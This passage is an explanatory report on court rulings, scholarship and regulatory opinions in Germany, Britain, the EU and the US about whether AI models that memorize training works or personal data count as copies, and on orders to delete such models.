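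The same Munich court ruled for GEMA again on July 31, 2026, this time against Suno, whose model generates music. The court found infringement because relatively simple prompts made the model reproduce the songs, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also loses some detail (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).

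The order against Suno covers six songs. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that Suno must stop storing the songs as parameters in the model and stop offering that model in Germany. Moving the model to servers in another country would therefore not be enough to comply.

The OpenAI ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The Munich judges had expected the EU's highest court to clarify the law in Like Company's case, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. That may not happen soon, since Advocate General Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles.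 He did say that EU law generally permits training, but he described some of his views on such hypothetical matters as provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

### The London ruling

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued the model's developer, Stability AI.

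Getty dropped most of its copyright claims during the case. It had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them, so the block helped to end that part of the dispute without any change to the model.

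Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The court disagreed because it found that Stable Diffusion had never contained or stored Getty's pictures. But as Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* explains, Getty had not claimed that it did. Getty argued that under British law, an infringing copy doesn't have to contain the work, as long as making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

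The two courts therefore disagree less than they appear to. The Munich judges had evidence that simple questions produced specific lyrics, while the London judge did not have to decide what happens when a model has memorized a work. A British court could accept the reasoning in the Getty case and still find that a language model containing most of a novel is a copy.

In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The judge called the question new and important, and one on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Because the appeal concerns the meaning of that term, it may not settle whether memorization creates a copy.

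### How US courts might decide

No US court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. US law defines a copy as a material object from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, either directly or with the help of a machine. This clearly covers a DVD, which people need a player to watch, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that produces a passage once in a thousand tries.

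Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to call a model a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract from it. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably be a copy of the first Harry Potter novel but not of *Sandman Slim*. They find this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley discloses that he has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, though he was not working for any clients by July 2026.

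Cooper and Grimmelmann take a broader view and consider a model a copy of any training text that someone can reconstruct from it by any means, however difficult. Cooper co-wrote both papers, but the papers have different aims. The earlier one argues for what "copy" should mean, given how the technology works, while the later one mainly predicts what courts will do.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a filter doesn't change whether the model is a copy, because the filter affects only whether memorized text comes out.

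Under Lemley and Cooper's approach, the outcome could depend on how a court tests the model. If the court uses the chatbot as customers do, a good filter could make extraction difficult enough that the model doesn't count as a copy, but the filter is irrelevant if the court tests the weights alone. Testing the weights alone is more realistic for open-weight models.

A model that counts as a copy may still be lawful in the United States. Google's scanned books were copies, but fair use allowed Google to keep them. But if a court found that a model was an infringing copy, it could order the model destroyed under copyright law. If it did, the developer could not filter the model's output instead of retraining.

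### Personal data in the weights

European privacy regulators have asked whether language models themselves contain personal data. If a model does, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to its answers. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store personal data, and that people's rights therefore apply only to a system's inputs and outputs.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national authorities, rejected such a general rule that December in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that authorities have to examine each model. A developer can treat a model as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that someone might reasonably use:

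- that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
- that a user could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to.

An output filter mainly helps with the second condition. It doesn't protect against someone who can study the weights directly, so an open-weight model needs stronger protection than one that only a company's own staff can reach. The Board counts output filters among the measures that can reduce the risk to individuals, so they may support a developer's case for using personal data even when the model isn't anonymous.

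The Board says that if a developer has broken the law, an authority can order the developer to delete part of the training data. If that isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. The Irish regulator, which asked for the opinion, is now also handling noyb's complaints about false statements by ChatGPT.

### Orders to delete models

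The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models. It bases these orders on how a company got or used the data and doesn't need to show that a model ever reproduced any of it.

| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app | 2021 | Kept photos after users had deactivated their accounts, and misled users about face recognition | The photos, and face-recognition models developed with users' pictures |
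| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Collected children's data through a diet app without their parents' permission | The data and any algorithms built from it |
| Ring, a maker of home cameras | 2023 | Let staff watch private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Videos it had reviewed unlawfully, and models derived from them |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters | The images and any algorithms developed from them |

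These orders are meant to stop a company from continuing to benefit from data it should not have used. A filter would have let Everalbum keep a face-recognition model built from its users' photos, even if the model never displayed a photo.

All four companies settled, so no court ruled in these cases on how far the FTC's power extends. None of the orders concerned a large language model. Ring could delete the models derived from its customers' videos and still sell cameras, but an AI company might lose its main product and have to spend millions of dollars on retraining. A regulator would have to decide whether a small amount of unlawful data justifies such a cost.

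### What the New York Times case could settle

The lawsuit by the *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft could produce the most important US ruling so far on chatbots and copying. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to rule on fair use without a trial. He had not ruled as of November 2, 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

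The US government has supported OpenAI and Microsoft, telling the court that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The news organizations reply that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

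Judge Stein may have to decide which evidence of copying matters. Experts found very few copies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but extracted much longer passages with prompts designed to elicit them. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), which supports neither side, argues that judges should assess how transformative a model is by its outputs "under realistic conditions". If Stein agrees, a filter that works for ordinary users would help OpenAI's defence even if experts can get around it. If he gives more weight to what experts can extract, developers will have a stronger reason to change their models.

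The publishers also claim that particular answers infringe their copyright, and Stein refused to dismiss those claims in 2025. Those claims could succeed even if training is fair use, because permission to train on an article doesn't automatically include permission to distribute copies of it. A filter would affect these claims more directly, since OpenAI doesn't have to defend copies that the filter blocks.

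A ruling on fair use might leave open whether the model is a copy. Lemley and Cooper note that the training cases concern the copies developers make while preparing and using the training data, and that the companies admit making these copies and defend them as fair use. Stein could decide that those copies were lawful without deciding what the finished weights contain. He could also find that the parties disagree about important facts and send some or all of the dispute to trial. The losing side can appeal to the court that decided the Google Books case, but other appeals courts would not have to follow its ruling.
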